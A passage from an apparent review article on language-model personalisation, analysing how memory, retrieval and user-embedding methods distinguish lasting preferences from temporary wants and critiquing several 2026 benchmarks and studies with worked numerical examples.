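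Suppose the service makes the first viewer's videos harder to stop watching but no better. As p rises from 0 to 5/6, the average session grows from 10 videos to 15, while the viewer's benefit falls from 5 to 0. If p rises any further, the viewer quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the longest sessions always leave the viewer with no benefit.

More compelling videos can also be better ones. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the viewer's benefit first increases with p, reaching 6 at p = 0.5, where sessions average 11 videos. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.90, where sessions average 18.6 videos. Past some point, then, longer sessions mean less benefit to the viewer, and the service can't tell where that point is. This problem arises even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the service wants to benefit its users.

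A lasting pattern can differ from a preference the user endorses. The recipe user wanted a ten-minute supper only in passing, but she would endorse that want without hesitation. Someone who watches videos until two every morning and regrets it has a lasting pattern that they don't endorse. Averaging removes the supper request and keeps the video habit. Retrieval would also find plenty of examples of the habit, because they fill the user's history.

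The model applies less directly to a language assistant. Typing "keep it short" takes more thought than letting the next video play, so a history of written requests is probably better evidence of what a person endorses than a history of clicks. The model also rests on the assumption that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly adopt this as a perspective, but it is disputable, since people can also be too strict with themselves about how they relax.

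More behaviour of the same kind won't show which self made a choice. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining behavioural models with small amounts of other data. An assistant could, for example, ask Ruth a week later whether the short answers had served her well. In the model, the reflective self also decides whether to come back, so return visits are better evidence than long sessions. But they show only that the expected benefit is above zero, and both of the viewers described above would return.

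### How much of what people express is stable?

Averaging matters most if passing influences account for much of what people do. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they collected three posts from three different subreddits (the site's discussion communities). Two text-analysis tools extracted features from each post. GPT-4o then used the features to fill in psychological questionnaires as if it had written the post, which produced 26 scores for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

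Their measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(σ) + Var(ε)).

Harry and colleagues divide a score into a stable part, a part specific to the occasion, and measurement error. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variation that lies between people, averaged 0.26 with one tool and 0.28 with the other. They conclude that the other 72 to 74 per cent is within a person, and that context shapes expressed psychology two to three times as much as stable differences do.

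That conclusion is too strong, because everything that isn't stable counts as context, including GPT-4o's mistakes. *Personas Are Not People* also notes that the figure includes measurement noise. There may be a lot of noise, because when the two tools scored the same trait in the same posts, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. The average correlation rises to 0.71 when all 26 scores for a post are compared together, but this could be because some scales run higher than others for everybody.

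Harry and colleagues reply that pure noise would make the ICC vary more among the 26 scores. But with 1,667 people, noise could give very similar ICCs for all 26. The average of three random scores varies by chance, with a third of the variance of a single score. An estimate that counts the variance of these averages as stable differences between users would give an ICC of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 0.25 even if the posts had been assigned to users at random. The reported values run from 0.25 to 0.31. The standard estimate for the statistical model Harry and colleagues name corrects for this, but they list among their limitations that sampling error inflates their figure for stable differences. If the figure is inflated in this way, the posts may contain hardly any measurable stability.

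Another of their checks raises doubts about the role of context. They subtracted each subreddit's average from the scores of its posts. If the community explained most of the variation within a person, this should have raised the ICC considerably, but the ICC fell slightly, from 0.273 to 0.266. Context does have some effect. For instance, posts in a depression forum scored higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance scored higher on achievement. But the study doesn't establish how much of a person's variation it explains.

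Even if the headline ICC of 0.26 is right, it would be a reason to average over items rather than give up on lasting preferences. It means that everything else varies 2.85 times as much as the stable part, compared with four times in the earlier example of short histories. If the passing parts are independent, the stable part accounts for 58 per cent of the variation in an average of four items and 97 per cent in an average of 100.

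None of this measures preferences about answers. More direct evidence could come from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), in which 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences over 13 weeks.

Harry and colleagues also tested whether language models respond to a user's state when the prompt describes it. They gave three models 127 questions with descriptions of six psychological types, such as distressed or driven, and compared the meaning of the answers. The models changed their answers when given any description, but the differences between types fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The comparison may miss changes of tone, because two answers with the same content can get similar scores even if one is more reassuring. Still, accurately describing a user's passing state to a model doesn't guarantee that the answer will suit that state.

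### What a deployed assistant chooses to remember

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short written facts about a user for later conversations. OpenAI's rules exclude short-lived facts unless the user asks ChatGPT to save them, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers audited 2,050 saved entries from users who donated their ChatGPT records.

ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of the entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues identified users' requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently. Even so, the software evidently selects most of what is kept.

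About 52 per cent of the entries contained psychological information, which includes emotions, desires and beliefs. One example records that the user is afraid of failure, especially in major career decisions. That could describe the user's character, or how they felt in the week before a job interview.

Dash and colleagues also found that 84 per cent of the entries were based directly on what the user had said. This measures whether an entry matches the conversation, not how long it stays true. "Prefers short answers" would be an accurate record of Ruth's deadline week but would be misleading by the following Monday.

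### Testing wants that have expired

A direct test needs users whose passing wants have known end dates. A want tied to a trip or a purchase, for example, expires when the trip or purchase is over. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 200 users whose wants have such end dates, built from more than a million records of social media activity. GPT-5.5 used these records to write out each user's preferences and fill in posts, messages and chatbot conversations.

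The benchmark separates long-term from short-term preferences mainly by the amount of evidence. A deliberate action, such as a like or a comment, counts as one point, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, counts as half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points from deliberate actions or 50 from implicit ones, while a short-term want needs only three points. This rule would classify Ruth correctly, because her ten brief requests pass the lower threshold and her 90 detailed ones pass the higher one. But 25 brief requests in a busier deadline week would also pass the higher threshold, because the score depends on the number of actions rather than the time they span.

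Jiang and colleagues tested several ways of giving GPT-5.5 a user's history. In the first test in the table, the model answers a question after a preference has changed or a short-term want has expired. In the second, it ranks posts for the user's feed before and after a want expires. Higher scores are better.

| What GPT-5.5 uses | Answering after a change or expiry | Ranking around an expiry |
|---|---|---|
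| The full history | 73.1 | 56.4 |
| A text profile, updated over time | 79.7 | 46.2 |
| Facts retrieved by Mem0 | 56.9 | 57.7 |
| Its own searches through the history files | 67.9 | 60.3 |

The text profile scores almost 23 points higher than retrieval in the first test but more than 11 points lower in the second. It also beats the full history in the first test while using about 4,600 tokens per question instead of 413,000. The pattern is the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash, where using a text profile instead of the full history raises the first score from 63.7 to 67.4 and lowers the second from 51.3 to 44.9.

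A profile may help a model avoid outdated details because it leaves many of them out. Retrieval may do better at ranking because ranking also covers the period when a short-term want is still active and its details are useful. Jiang and colleagues observe more generally that compact memories lose exact details needed for ranking. However, the ranking results may be partly due to chance. All the reported scores on that test match whole numbers of successes out of 78, so it probably has only 78 cases. The profile would then trail retrieval by nine cases.

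The first test also combines expired wants with lasting changes of preference, so its scores don't show which of the two a method handles well. The benchmark covers only 30 days, which is too short to show that a preference holds over months.

The way the users were made is a more serious problem for this question. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten real people with similar interests and draws each artificial user's activity from the pool. This preserves how often people do things but deliberately breaks up each person's sequence of actions. If one person in the pool spends a week planning a wedding, that week's activity may be scattered among several artificial users. A method would need the order and timing of one person's behaviour to tell a brief burst of activity from a habit.

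Jiang and colleagues call Mem0 a "vector-based memory", but it is a form of retrieval, not a user embedding. None of the studies discussed here compares how well user embeddings and retrieval distinguish lasting preferences from passing wants. The case for averaging is based on the arithmetic above and on indirect evidence.

### Storing the two parts separately

Some systems try to represent lasting preferences explicitly. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* gives a frozen model one vector for the user's "stable behavioral dispositions" and another for a group of similar users. The first vector is an average of the user's past items, weighting the t-th oldest in proportion to exp(√t). Recent items get more weight on the reasoning that they better reflect current preferences, and the square root is meant to keep them from dominating.

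In a history of 100 items, the item 13 places before the newest gets about half the newest one's weight, and the last ten items together get 43 per cent of the total weight. With these weights, Ruth's supposedly stable disposition scores about 0.13 (0.57 − 0.43, calculated from unrounded weights), so one hurried week almost cancels months of requests for detail. A plain average of her scores gives 0.80.

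The system nonetheless predicts well on LaMP. Its accuracy on film tags is 0.531, compared with 0.503 for PPlug and 0.490 for dense retrieval. Its rating error is 0.260, compared with 0.314 for PPlug and 0.414 for dense retrieval. But these tests use the time-based split, which asks for predictions about each user's newest items, so extra weight on recent behaviour can help even if the vector captures nothing stable.

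*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents BLUE, a method that keeps a text profile for long-term preferences and adds the user's last ten interactions for short-term ones. A small language model writes the profile from the user's history. A frozen embedding model then encodes the profile once alone and once with the last ten interactions. Reinforcement learning rewards the small model when both vectors are close to the item the user chose next and far from other items. It also rewards the small model for picking that item from a list using only the profile.

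Tan and colleagues trained BLUE on clothing purchases, then tested it on clothing, other products and Google reviews of local places. For each user, the embedding model ranked 100 candidates, including the true next item. The table shows how often the model ranked that item in the top ten. Random ranking would do so 10 per cent of the time.

| What the embedding model encodes | Clothing | Books | Electronics | Sports | Local places |
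|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last ten items | 0.168 | 0.215 | 0.177 | 0.246 | 0.342 |
| Whole history | 0.175 | 0.256 | 0.209 | 0.254 | 0.242 |
| BLUE's profile | 0.266 | 0.466 | 0.250 | 0.368 | 0.367 |
| Profile and last ten items | 0.306 | 0.516 | 0.267 | 0.376 | 0.436 |

The profile alone beats the last ten items in every category, and using both does best. Adding recent items to the profile helps most for local places and almost not at all for sports goods. Perhaps they help with local places because the last few places someone reviewed show which part of the state they are in.

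Combining the profile with the last ten items helps more when a frozen Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights reads both as text. The model correctly picked the next item of clothing from a list 43 per cent of the time with either the profile or the ten items, and 56 per cent of the time with both. Its rating error for clothing was 1.60 stars with the profile, 1.26 with the ten items and 1.02 with both. BLUE's profiles predict ratings poorly on their own, as did the written profiles that Yoon and colleagues tested.

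Tan and colleagues interpret these gains as evidence that the profile captures stable preferences and the recent items capture short-term intent. A simpler explanation is that ten real items contain product names and ratings that any summary leaves out, however old the items are. Replacing the last ten items with ten from a year earlier would help distinguish between these explanations. If the older items helped as much, the gain from recent items would have little to do with short-term intent.

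The researchers also retrained BLUE without some of its rewards. The table shows their results averaged across clothing, books and local places. All of the results use both the profile and the last ten items.

| Rewards used in training | True item in top ten | Next item picked from a list |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.419 | 0.579 |
| No reward for the vector of profile and recent items | 0.406 | 0.545 |
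| No reward for the vector of the profile alone | 0.401 | 0.526 |
| Neither of these two | 0.352 | 0.508 |
| No reward for picking the next item from the profile | 0.420 | 0.542 |

Removing either vector reward lowers the score in the ranking test by less than 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.067. The two rewards therefore seem largely interchangeable, which we would not expect if the system learned lasting preferences from one and passing wants from the other. Both reward the system for predicting the user's next item. A long-term profile would need a different target, such as what the user chooses several months later.

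The paper's example shows how hard it is to tell what a profile has captured. A shopper's history includes workwear, jewellery and casual clothes. The main text attributes BLUE's success to identifying a core preference for practical workwear and ignoring occasional purchases such as children's clothing. The caption gives the opposite account, that the other methods concentrated on workwear while BLUE took account of the children's clothing and correctly predicted a baby product. The baby product could be a gift, and so a passing want, or the first of many purchases by a new parent. The next item is the same in both cases, so rewarding a correct prediction can't train the profile writer to tell them apart.

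## What happens when a user's preferences change?

Suppose that Ruth's deadline passes and she goes on asking for brief answers. She has moved to a job where nobody has time for long ones, so her preference has changed for good. If the service uses a plain average of her requests, the average after m brief ones is

(90 − m)/(90 + m).

This reaches zero at m = 90 and turns negative with the 91st brief request. She made the first ten in a single week, but at her earlier rate of about three a week, the other 81 would take half a year.

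Giving recent requests more weight shortens the delay. One common rule uses a half-life. With a half-life of 20 requests, a request counts half as much as one sent 20 requests later. The table compares this rule with the plain average, the latest four requests and the weights from *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, which grow with exp(√t).

| Rule | Score after ten brief requests | Brief requests needed for a negative score |
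|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 91 |
| Half-life of 20 requests | 0.40 | 20 |
| Weights that grow with exp(√t) | 0.13 | 13 |
| Latest four requests | −1.0 | 3 |

The faster rules do worse when the change is temporary. The latest-four rule turns negative on the third brief request of the deadline week. If Ruth had wanted detail again on Monday, the score would not have become positive until her third new request for it. The half-life rule stays positive through all ten brief requests, but 20 of them in a busier week would turn it negative too. Counting each week once, as in the earlier example, protects against a burst of any size, but a lasting change would then take 31 weeks to turn the average negative.

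### Why no weighting rule can settle the question

After ten brief requests, a deadline week and a new job have still left the same record, so any weighting rule treats them alike. A different half-life only changes which Ruth gets the wrong answer. (The record would also look the same if the assistant's own short answers had accustomed her to brevity.)

Bayes' rule shows what would help:

odds of a lasting change after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | lasting) / P(record | passing).

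If ten requests for brevity in a week are equally likely whether Ruth's preference has changed or she is responding to a deadline, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the requests don't change the odds. Suppose that one in five such runs of requests lasts, so the odds of a lasting change are 1 to 4. Ruth then asks for brevity again a week after the deadline. If that request is nine times as likely from someone whose preference has changed, the odds become 9 to 4, a probability of 69 per cent. In this example, the one later request is stronger evidence of a changed preference than all ten from the deadline week.

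The service could also ask Ruth, or look for evidence in what she writes. A real history contains text as well as scores, and she might mention in passing that she has a new job. The model would then have to infer how the job affects the answers she wants.

### How often events change what people want

The right starting odds depend on how often people's preferences change. Li and colleagues estimated this in the 13-week study that accompanies their benchmark, HorizonBench. Every two weeks, each of the 160 participants described a new experience they had planned, chose six preferences that it might affect and rated them from one to seven. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again.

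Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5 per cent of 470 events changed preferences (95 per cent interval 13.2 to 21.9). The figure depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 69.6 per cent at one point, 45.7 per cent at two and 6.6 per cent at four.

Some of these changes may not be due to the events. People may rate the same preference differently on two days for no particular reason. A comparison with events that participants cancelled would show how often this happens, but the estimate leaves those events out. It also covers only two weeks, so it includes wants that faded soon afterwards. The full dataset follows the ratings for longer and could help separate these from lasting changes. The participants were also unusual, because almost all were under 40 and 87 per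 cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

### Inferring a new preference from an event

HorizonBench tests whether language models can infer a preference that a user has not stated. Language models write six months of conversation for each simulated user, averaging about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens, while the software keeps a hidden list of the user's preferences. Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing preferences, which Li and colleagues chose to fall within their human estimate. Each change gives clearly different values to a connected group of two to five preferences. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what she now prefers.

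In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup wants someone to listen, and she likes stories and imagery. After a fire at her restaurant and other events, the simulation changes her preference to step-by-step plans. Later, she is nervous before a radio debate and asks for a "confidence jolt". The model has to choose among five replies, each written to suit a different preference. The correct reply gives her three steps to follow, while the one that suits her old preference describes her walking to City Hall at dawn.

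The link between an event and a new preference isn't always obvious, as when a fire leads someone to prefer numbered steps. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether people could infer the new preferences. They gave three people the user's side of the event conversation, her earlier preference and five possible current ones. The majority chose the intended preference for 52 of 60 questions, including 30 of the 36 where the event was the only evidence. People could therefore infer most of the new preferences, but their task was easier than the models' because they knew which event and which preference to consider.

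The November 2026 version has 4,245 synthetic questions about 360 users, and in 2,484 of the questions the user's preference has changed. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five language models all answered it wrongly without the full history, which removed more than 90 per cent of the candidates. This filter excludes questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, but it also makes the remaining questions hard, so the scores don't show how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

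Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main comparison, chose the right reply 52.8 per cent of the time. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which is possible because the filter removes questions whose most natural-looking reply is correct. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7 per cent when Li and colleagues required only three of the five filtering models to fail a question.

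All 25 models did worse when a preference had changed, but the average share of questions answered correctly fell only from 27.9 to 25.1 per cent. Since the models did poorly even when nothing had changed, they must have other difficulties, such as finding the preference in a long history or recognising which reply fits it.

When the models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Li and colleagues treat this excess as evidence that models keep following old preferences, although most of it comes from the 981 questions written by OpenAI's o3 model, where the figure is 38.2 per cent. The figure is 25.7 per cent for questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 per cent for those by Gemini 3 Flash. These two sets make up three-quarters of the benchmark.

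The evidence is stronger in a separate set of questions with shorter histories, where users had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. There, the models chose the outdated reply in 47.7 per cent of their errors, and the gap between changed and unchanged preferences widened to 5.7 points. Old preferences therefore seem to bias models towards outdated replies, but the size of the effect depends on how the questions were made.

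The models also didn't just choose the more frequent preference. The new preference appeared more often than the old one in about two-thirds of the histories, yet accuracy on o3's questions was only 20.8 per cent in those cases, compared with 34.4 per cent when the old one was more frequent. An averaging method might benefit from such counts, but Li and colleagues didn't test user embeddings. The counts are hard to reconcile with a later sample of 200 histories, 109 of which contained no expression of the new preference.

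### Why retrieval misses the event

Li and colleagues then tested five of the models with ten retrieved turns instead of the full history. The table shows accuracy on questions where the preference had changed. For dense retrieval, it shows the better result from two encoders.

| Model | Full history | BM25 | Ten latest turns | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 40.6% |
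| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 26.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3% | 18.0% | 14.1% | 17.6% |

Every form of retrieval lowered accuracy for every model. Retrieval also raised the share of errors in which the models chose the outdated reply, from about 30 per cent with the full history to between 37 and 47 per cent.

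A question about how to encourage someone before a debate has little in common with a conversation about a restaurant fire. BM25 found the conversation with the relevant event for only 18.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 22.1 per cent expected from a random selection of the same size. Scoring past messages by the evidence they add, as Qin and colleagues do, might help if the scoring model could detect the connection between the question and the event.

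Mem0, which stores facts extracted from the conversation, scored 19.9 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the answering model. GPT-4.1 scored 19.3 per cent with the full history, and guessing would give about the same. Because GPT-4.1 couldn't use the evidence even when it had all of it, we can learn little about Mem0 from this comparison. A test with Claude Opus 4.5 would have been more informative.

### What one explicit sentence changes

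Better retrieval would not be enough if models can't interpret the conversations it returns. Li and colleagues tested this on 200 questions with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They kept only the conversations in the history that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or later expressed the new preference. In another condition, they added a sentence in which the user says her preference changed after the event and states the new one.

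| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes the model wrote from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Selecting the right conversations didn't improve accuracy for either GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Adding a sentence stating the user's change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. An unrelated sentence about clearing out an email inbox hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's score, so the model evidently had trouble inferring the change from the conversations alone.

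The result for Gemini 4 Argon is less clear. The sentence about the inbox raised its score by 4.6 points, for no apparent reason. A sentence that described the new preference without naming it raised the score by 6.7 points, only 2.1 more, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Gemini 4 Argon may already infer many of the changes and so gain less from being told about them.

GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong even when the change was stated outright. Some of the replies may be ambiguous. When the two models read each reply separately and had to name the preference it reflected, they gave the intended answer about 82 per cent of the time. HorizonBench therefore measures how well models match a reply to a known preference, as well as how well they notice that the preference has changed.

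The notes in the last row are a kind of text profile. Li and colleagues told both models to record any preference that had changed and why, but both models did worse with these notes than with the original conversations. On PersonaMem-v3, by contrast, a text profile beat the full history on questions about changed or expired preferences. A profile can help with a change that its writer recognises, but if the writer misses the change, the profile may leave out the event that would have revealed it.

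### Storing the change as a fact

If stating a change helps, a memory system could generate that statement. *TRANSMEM* (2026) presents a system that stores each change as a record of the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date the new one takes effect. When the recipe user starts to eat fish, the system would keep "eats no fish" as an ordinary fact and link it to a record that she has eaten fish since spring. Mem0's basic version would delete the old fact instead.

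The system sorts messages by topic. If a message belongs to a known topic but mentions mostly unfamiliar things, the system adds it to a list of possible changes. Once the list is long enough, a language model compares these messages with older facts and writes a record for each change it detects. When the user makes a new request, the system looks up facts that resemble it, follows their links to the records of changes, and continues from one change to the next while they remain relevant. The system can therefore find the record of a change that doesn't resemble the request, as long as the request resembles a fact connected to that record.

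The developers tested this on PersonaMem, a benchmark of conversations in which users' preferences change. The table shows results for two Qwen models with histories of about 120,000 tokens. "Latest" refers to the 689 questions about a user's most recent preference.

| Memory system | Qwen3-8B, all questions | Qwen3-8B, latest | Qwen3.5-27B, all questions | Qwen3.5-27B, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
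| Ordinary retrieval | 44.4% | 56.6% | 58.8% | 63.4% |
| Mem0 | 44.3% | 56.2% | 60.9% | 64.9% |
| Zep, which stores dated facts as a graph | 45.9% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 70.5% |
| The system in *TRANSMEM* | 48.0% | 56.8% | 64.7% | 69.2% |

The new system has the highest overall score with both models, even when competitors not shown here are included. But it has almost no advantage on questions about the user's latest preference, which bear most directly on preference drift. With the smaller model, it got one more of these questions right than ordinary retrieval did. With the larger model, it beat ordinary retrieval by almost six points but trailed Zep.

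Its largest gains came when users described a new situation and the model had to apply stored information about them. On those questions, the smaller model scored 53.2 per cent, compared with 32.2 per cent for ordinary retrieval. Removing the records of changes lowered the score by 5.9 points, so they account for only part of this difference. The rest must come from how the system stores and finds ordinary facts.

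The system can also record a change that hasn't happened. The waiting list prevents a single odd message from triggering a record, but ten brief requests from Ruth's deadline week could be enough to trigger one. The language model might then write that she used to want detail and now prefers brevity, and would have to give a reason for the change. A later model would probably give that record more weight than ten undated requests. *TRANSMEM* acknowledges that errors in detecting changes can spread to the answers, and recommends that users be able to inspect and correct their records.

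### Written memory and retrieval in longer tasks

An assistant that books restaurants and trips has to act on a changed preference as well as recognise it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 56 simulated users who have more than 2,000 preferences between them. Each user sets a series of tasks involving deliveries, local services or travel. Between tasks, the model receives new conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews. Many are irrelevant, but some may show that a preference has appeared, disappeared or changed.

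Chen and colleagues compare the full history with two kinds of memory. In one, the model writes and edits its own notes about the user. In the other, it retrieves past records. Each model attempts every task four times, and another language model judges the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best full-history score among the ten models that ran without extended reasoning. Its results were:

| Memory | Average success | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
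|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 45.6% | 65.2% | 26.7% |
| The model's own notes | 42.7% | 65.8% | 20.7% |
| Retrieved records | 42.4% | 61.8% | 24.7% |

The two kinds of memory have nearly the same average score but differ in consistency across repeated attempts. For all ten models, written notes gave a higher chance of at least one success, while retrieval gave a higher chance of succeeding every time. This may be because the wording of a note varies between attempts and sometimes misses a preference, whereas retrieval can return the same records each time. Chen and colleagues average their scores over all tasks, combining drift with tool use and the first discovery of preferences, so the scores don't show which kind of memory adapts better to change.

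### Training only on what is new

A service could also keep training on a user's recent behaviour. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) does this with a private adapter for each user, so it falls outside the frozen setting. It is still relevant because it is designed to separate lasting change from noise and combines a trained summary of the user with retrieval.

They divide each user's history into five periods. In each new period, the method scores every item by

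S = −log(p_adapted / p_base) + α log p_base,

where p_base is the probability that the original model gives to the user's text, and p_adapted is the probability with the user's current adapter. Kim and Kim use the average log-probability per token, so that long texts aren't at a disadvantage. The first term is high for texts that the adapter has not yet learned to predict. The second is low for garbled text, which neither model predicts well. The method trains the adapter on the top 30 per cent of items and stores those that remain hard to predict. It later retrieves from this store and averages the model's word predictions with and without the retrieved items.

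The tests used the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to write paper abstracts for 100 researchers and product reviews for 100 shoppers. The scores are ROUGE-1, averaged over the last four periods.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Retrieval from the current period | 0.301 | 0.276 |
| OPPU, trained on the current period | 0.319 | 0.307 |
| OPPU, trained on all periods so far | 0.300 | 0.309 |
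| Adapter trained on the top 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| The same adapter, with retrieval | 0.350 | 0.326 |

OPPU (2024) trains one adapter per user, and its developers reported that it coped well with shifts in users' behaviour. Kim and Kim tested it over several periods and found that the results depended on the training data. On abstracts, the score of the version trained on all data so far fell from 0.319 in the first test period to 0.282 in the fourth, while the version trained only on current data stayed near 0.32. Old data may have caused the decline, but so may repeated training on the same items. On reviews, the two versions did about equally well. Kim and Kim left out the stage in which the original OPPU first adapts the model to the task, so their results may understate what it can do.

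The full method clearly beats OPPU, but probably not because it detects drift. Kim and Kim varied α from zero to infinity, and the scores hardly changed. At infinity, the novelty term drops out, and the method picks texts to which the original model already assigns a high probability. This scores 0.323 on abstracts, compared with 0.324 for the standard setting. Choosing 30 per cent of the items at random gives 0.312, so the selection helps somewhat, but the benefit doesn't depend on measuring what is new about the user.

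The score also could not distinguish brief requests caused by Ruth's deadline from those caused by her new job. Brief requests are well formed and unfamiliar in both cases, so they would get high scores. Kim and Kim acknowledge that temporary changes may mislead the method.

They also simulated a sudden change by replacing two periods of a user's history with another person's, then switching back. Scores stayed within 0.007 of the original ones throughout. They take this as a sign of robustness, and the method may adapt quickly. But since a stranger's data made so little difference, much of the gain might come from practice at writing abstracts, no matter who wrote the earlier ones.

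Kim and Kim's data shows that people's writing changes over time. For abstracts, the distance between the first and last periods was 1.9 to 7.1 times the random variation within a user's history, depending on the measure, and for reviews it was 2.2 to 4.3 times. Kim and Kim do not call all of this preference change. A researcher who moves to a new field will use different words even if her taste in prose stays the same.

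### Putting the direction of change into a vector

*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) includes the direction in which each shopper's purchases are moving, to try to distinguish shoppers who are buying the same things now but have different histories. For example, one person buying running clothes this month may have done so for years, while another has just taken up exercise. A vector that describes only their current purchases would not separate them.

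The system describes each month of a shopper's history in words, and a frozen language model turns each description into a vector m. The direction of change is the difference between the last two,

d = m_last − m_previous.

A small network combines this with a weighted average of the months and a prediction for the next month. A recommender then uses the resulting vector to rank products. The experiment doesn't feed this vector to a language model, so it tests how to represent change but not whether such a vector would improve generated text.

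On purchases by about 99,000 Amazon customers, the system scored 0.0643 on NDCG@10, a measure that is higher when the right product is nearer the top of the first ten. UniSRec, an older method that doesn't model the direction of change, scored 0.0641. But UniSRec had the right product in its top ten more often, in 11.8 per cent of cases compared with 10.8 per cent.

Part of Bae's training objective rewards changes that continue in the same direction from month to month. Removing it raised the score slightly, to 0.0644. Without the division into months, the score was 0.0633, so information about time may improve the score a little. Bae concludes that no single component explains the system's advantage over weaker methods.

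The system beat UniSRec on NDCG@10 among the quarter of customers whose purchases changed most, by 0.0653 to 0.0612. It also had a small lead among the quarter who changed least, but UniSRec did better in the middle half. This pattern is hard to interpret, partly because the measure of change counts any new product as drift. The typical customer bought only new products every month, as people do when they don't need to replace what they already own. The categories will also vary a great deal by chance if someone buys only one or two things a month.

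A direction vector d would not show whether Ruth's first ten brief requests reflect a temporary change or a lasting one. If her score falls from +1 in one period to −1 in the next, d is −2 whether she has a deadline or a new job. Extending the trend would predict that she wants even shorter answers next week, which would increase the error if the change was temporary.

### How a stored vector goes out of date

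The calculations so far assume that the service updates Ruth's score after every request. A service that stores a user embedding may recompute it only once a day or once a month. Between updates, the frozen model receives the old vector, however much her preferences have changed.

Suppose the service refreshes her vector every 30 requests and last did so just before her first brief one. With a half-life of 20, her score would turn negative after 20 brief requests, but the model won't receive a negative score until after 30. The latest-four rule would otherwise need only three brief requests, but it also takes 30 here, so a rule that reacts quickly is of little use if the service rarely runs it.

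The methods described earlier differ in how quickly they can reflect a change in preferences. PPlug and the query-dependent part of Cao and colleagues' system can use a new item as soon as the service has encoded it, but the stored part of that system needs further training first. Personality Latents must be fitted to each person, and the time this takes discourages frequent updates. Embedding-to-Prefix is only as current as the recommender's vector.

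Retrieval can use a new interaction as soon as the service has indexed it, though the retriever may rank older ones higher. This matters most when a user states a change directly. If Ruth writes "from now on, keep it short", retrieval can put that sentence in the prompt for her next request. A plain average would count it as one brief request after 90 detailed ones and lower her score from 1 to 0.98. But retrieval may not find the sentence. On HorizonBench, BM25 found a statement of the user's current preference for 35.9 per cent of the questions, barely more than the 31.4 per cent expected from random selection. A service would do better to store such instructions separately and include them in every prompt.

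None of these studies measures how quickly a stored vector loses accuracy when used as input to a frozen language model. Bae tests a recommender, Kim and Kim update private adapters, and Li and colleagues give their models only text. Researchers could test this directly by computing each user's vector once and using it unchanged to predict the user's behaviour one, three and six months later. Comparing it with a vector refreshed every month would show how much accuracy is lost by not updating it. Comparing it with another user's vector would show how much personal information the old vector still contains.

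## Can personalisation strengthen a passing want?

Ruth's deadline is over and she wants detailed answers again, but the newest entries in her history are ten requests for brevity. On Monday she asks about the new regulation without specifying a length, and the assistant gives her a short answer. This is over-weighting, because the deadline week influences the answer more than it should. If the service then records the short answer as one she liked, it creates feedback by treating a length she never asked for as evidence of her taste. If short answers continue for months, the assistant may change Ruth's taste so that she comes to prefer them.

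Researchers can test for over-weighting with one answer per history. To test for feedback, they have to put the answers back into the history and run the system again. To find out whether an assistant changes people, they have to follow real people over time.

### How the loop runs

Suppose the service keeps a user embedding for Ruth and updates it every night. The embedding now favours short answers, so Monday's answer is short. Ruth finds most of what she needs and doesn't ask for more. If the service records only the lengths she asks for, Monday's exchange doesn't change her score. But if it counts every answer she doesn't complain about as a success, it adds another −1 to her score, and that night's update moves the embedding further towards short answers.

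Let m be the score in her vector and L her lasting preference, which is 1. The newest entry has weight w, and g is the share of that entry that reflects the answer she got instead of the answer she wanted. If the length of the answer follows the score exactly, each request changes the score to

m_new = (1 − w)m + w[(1 − g)L + g·m],

and the gap between the score and her real preference becomes

m_new − L = [1 − w(1 − g)](m − L).

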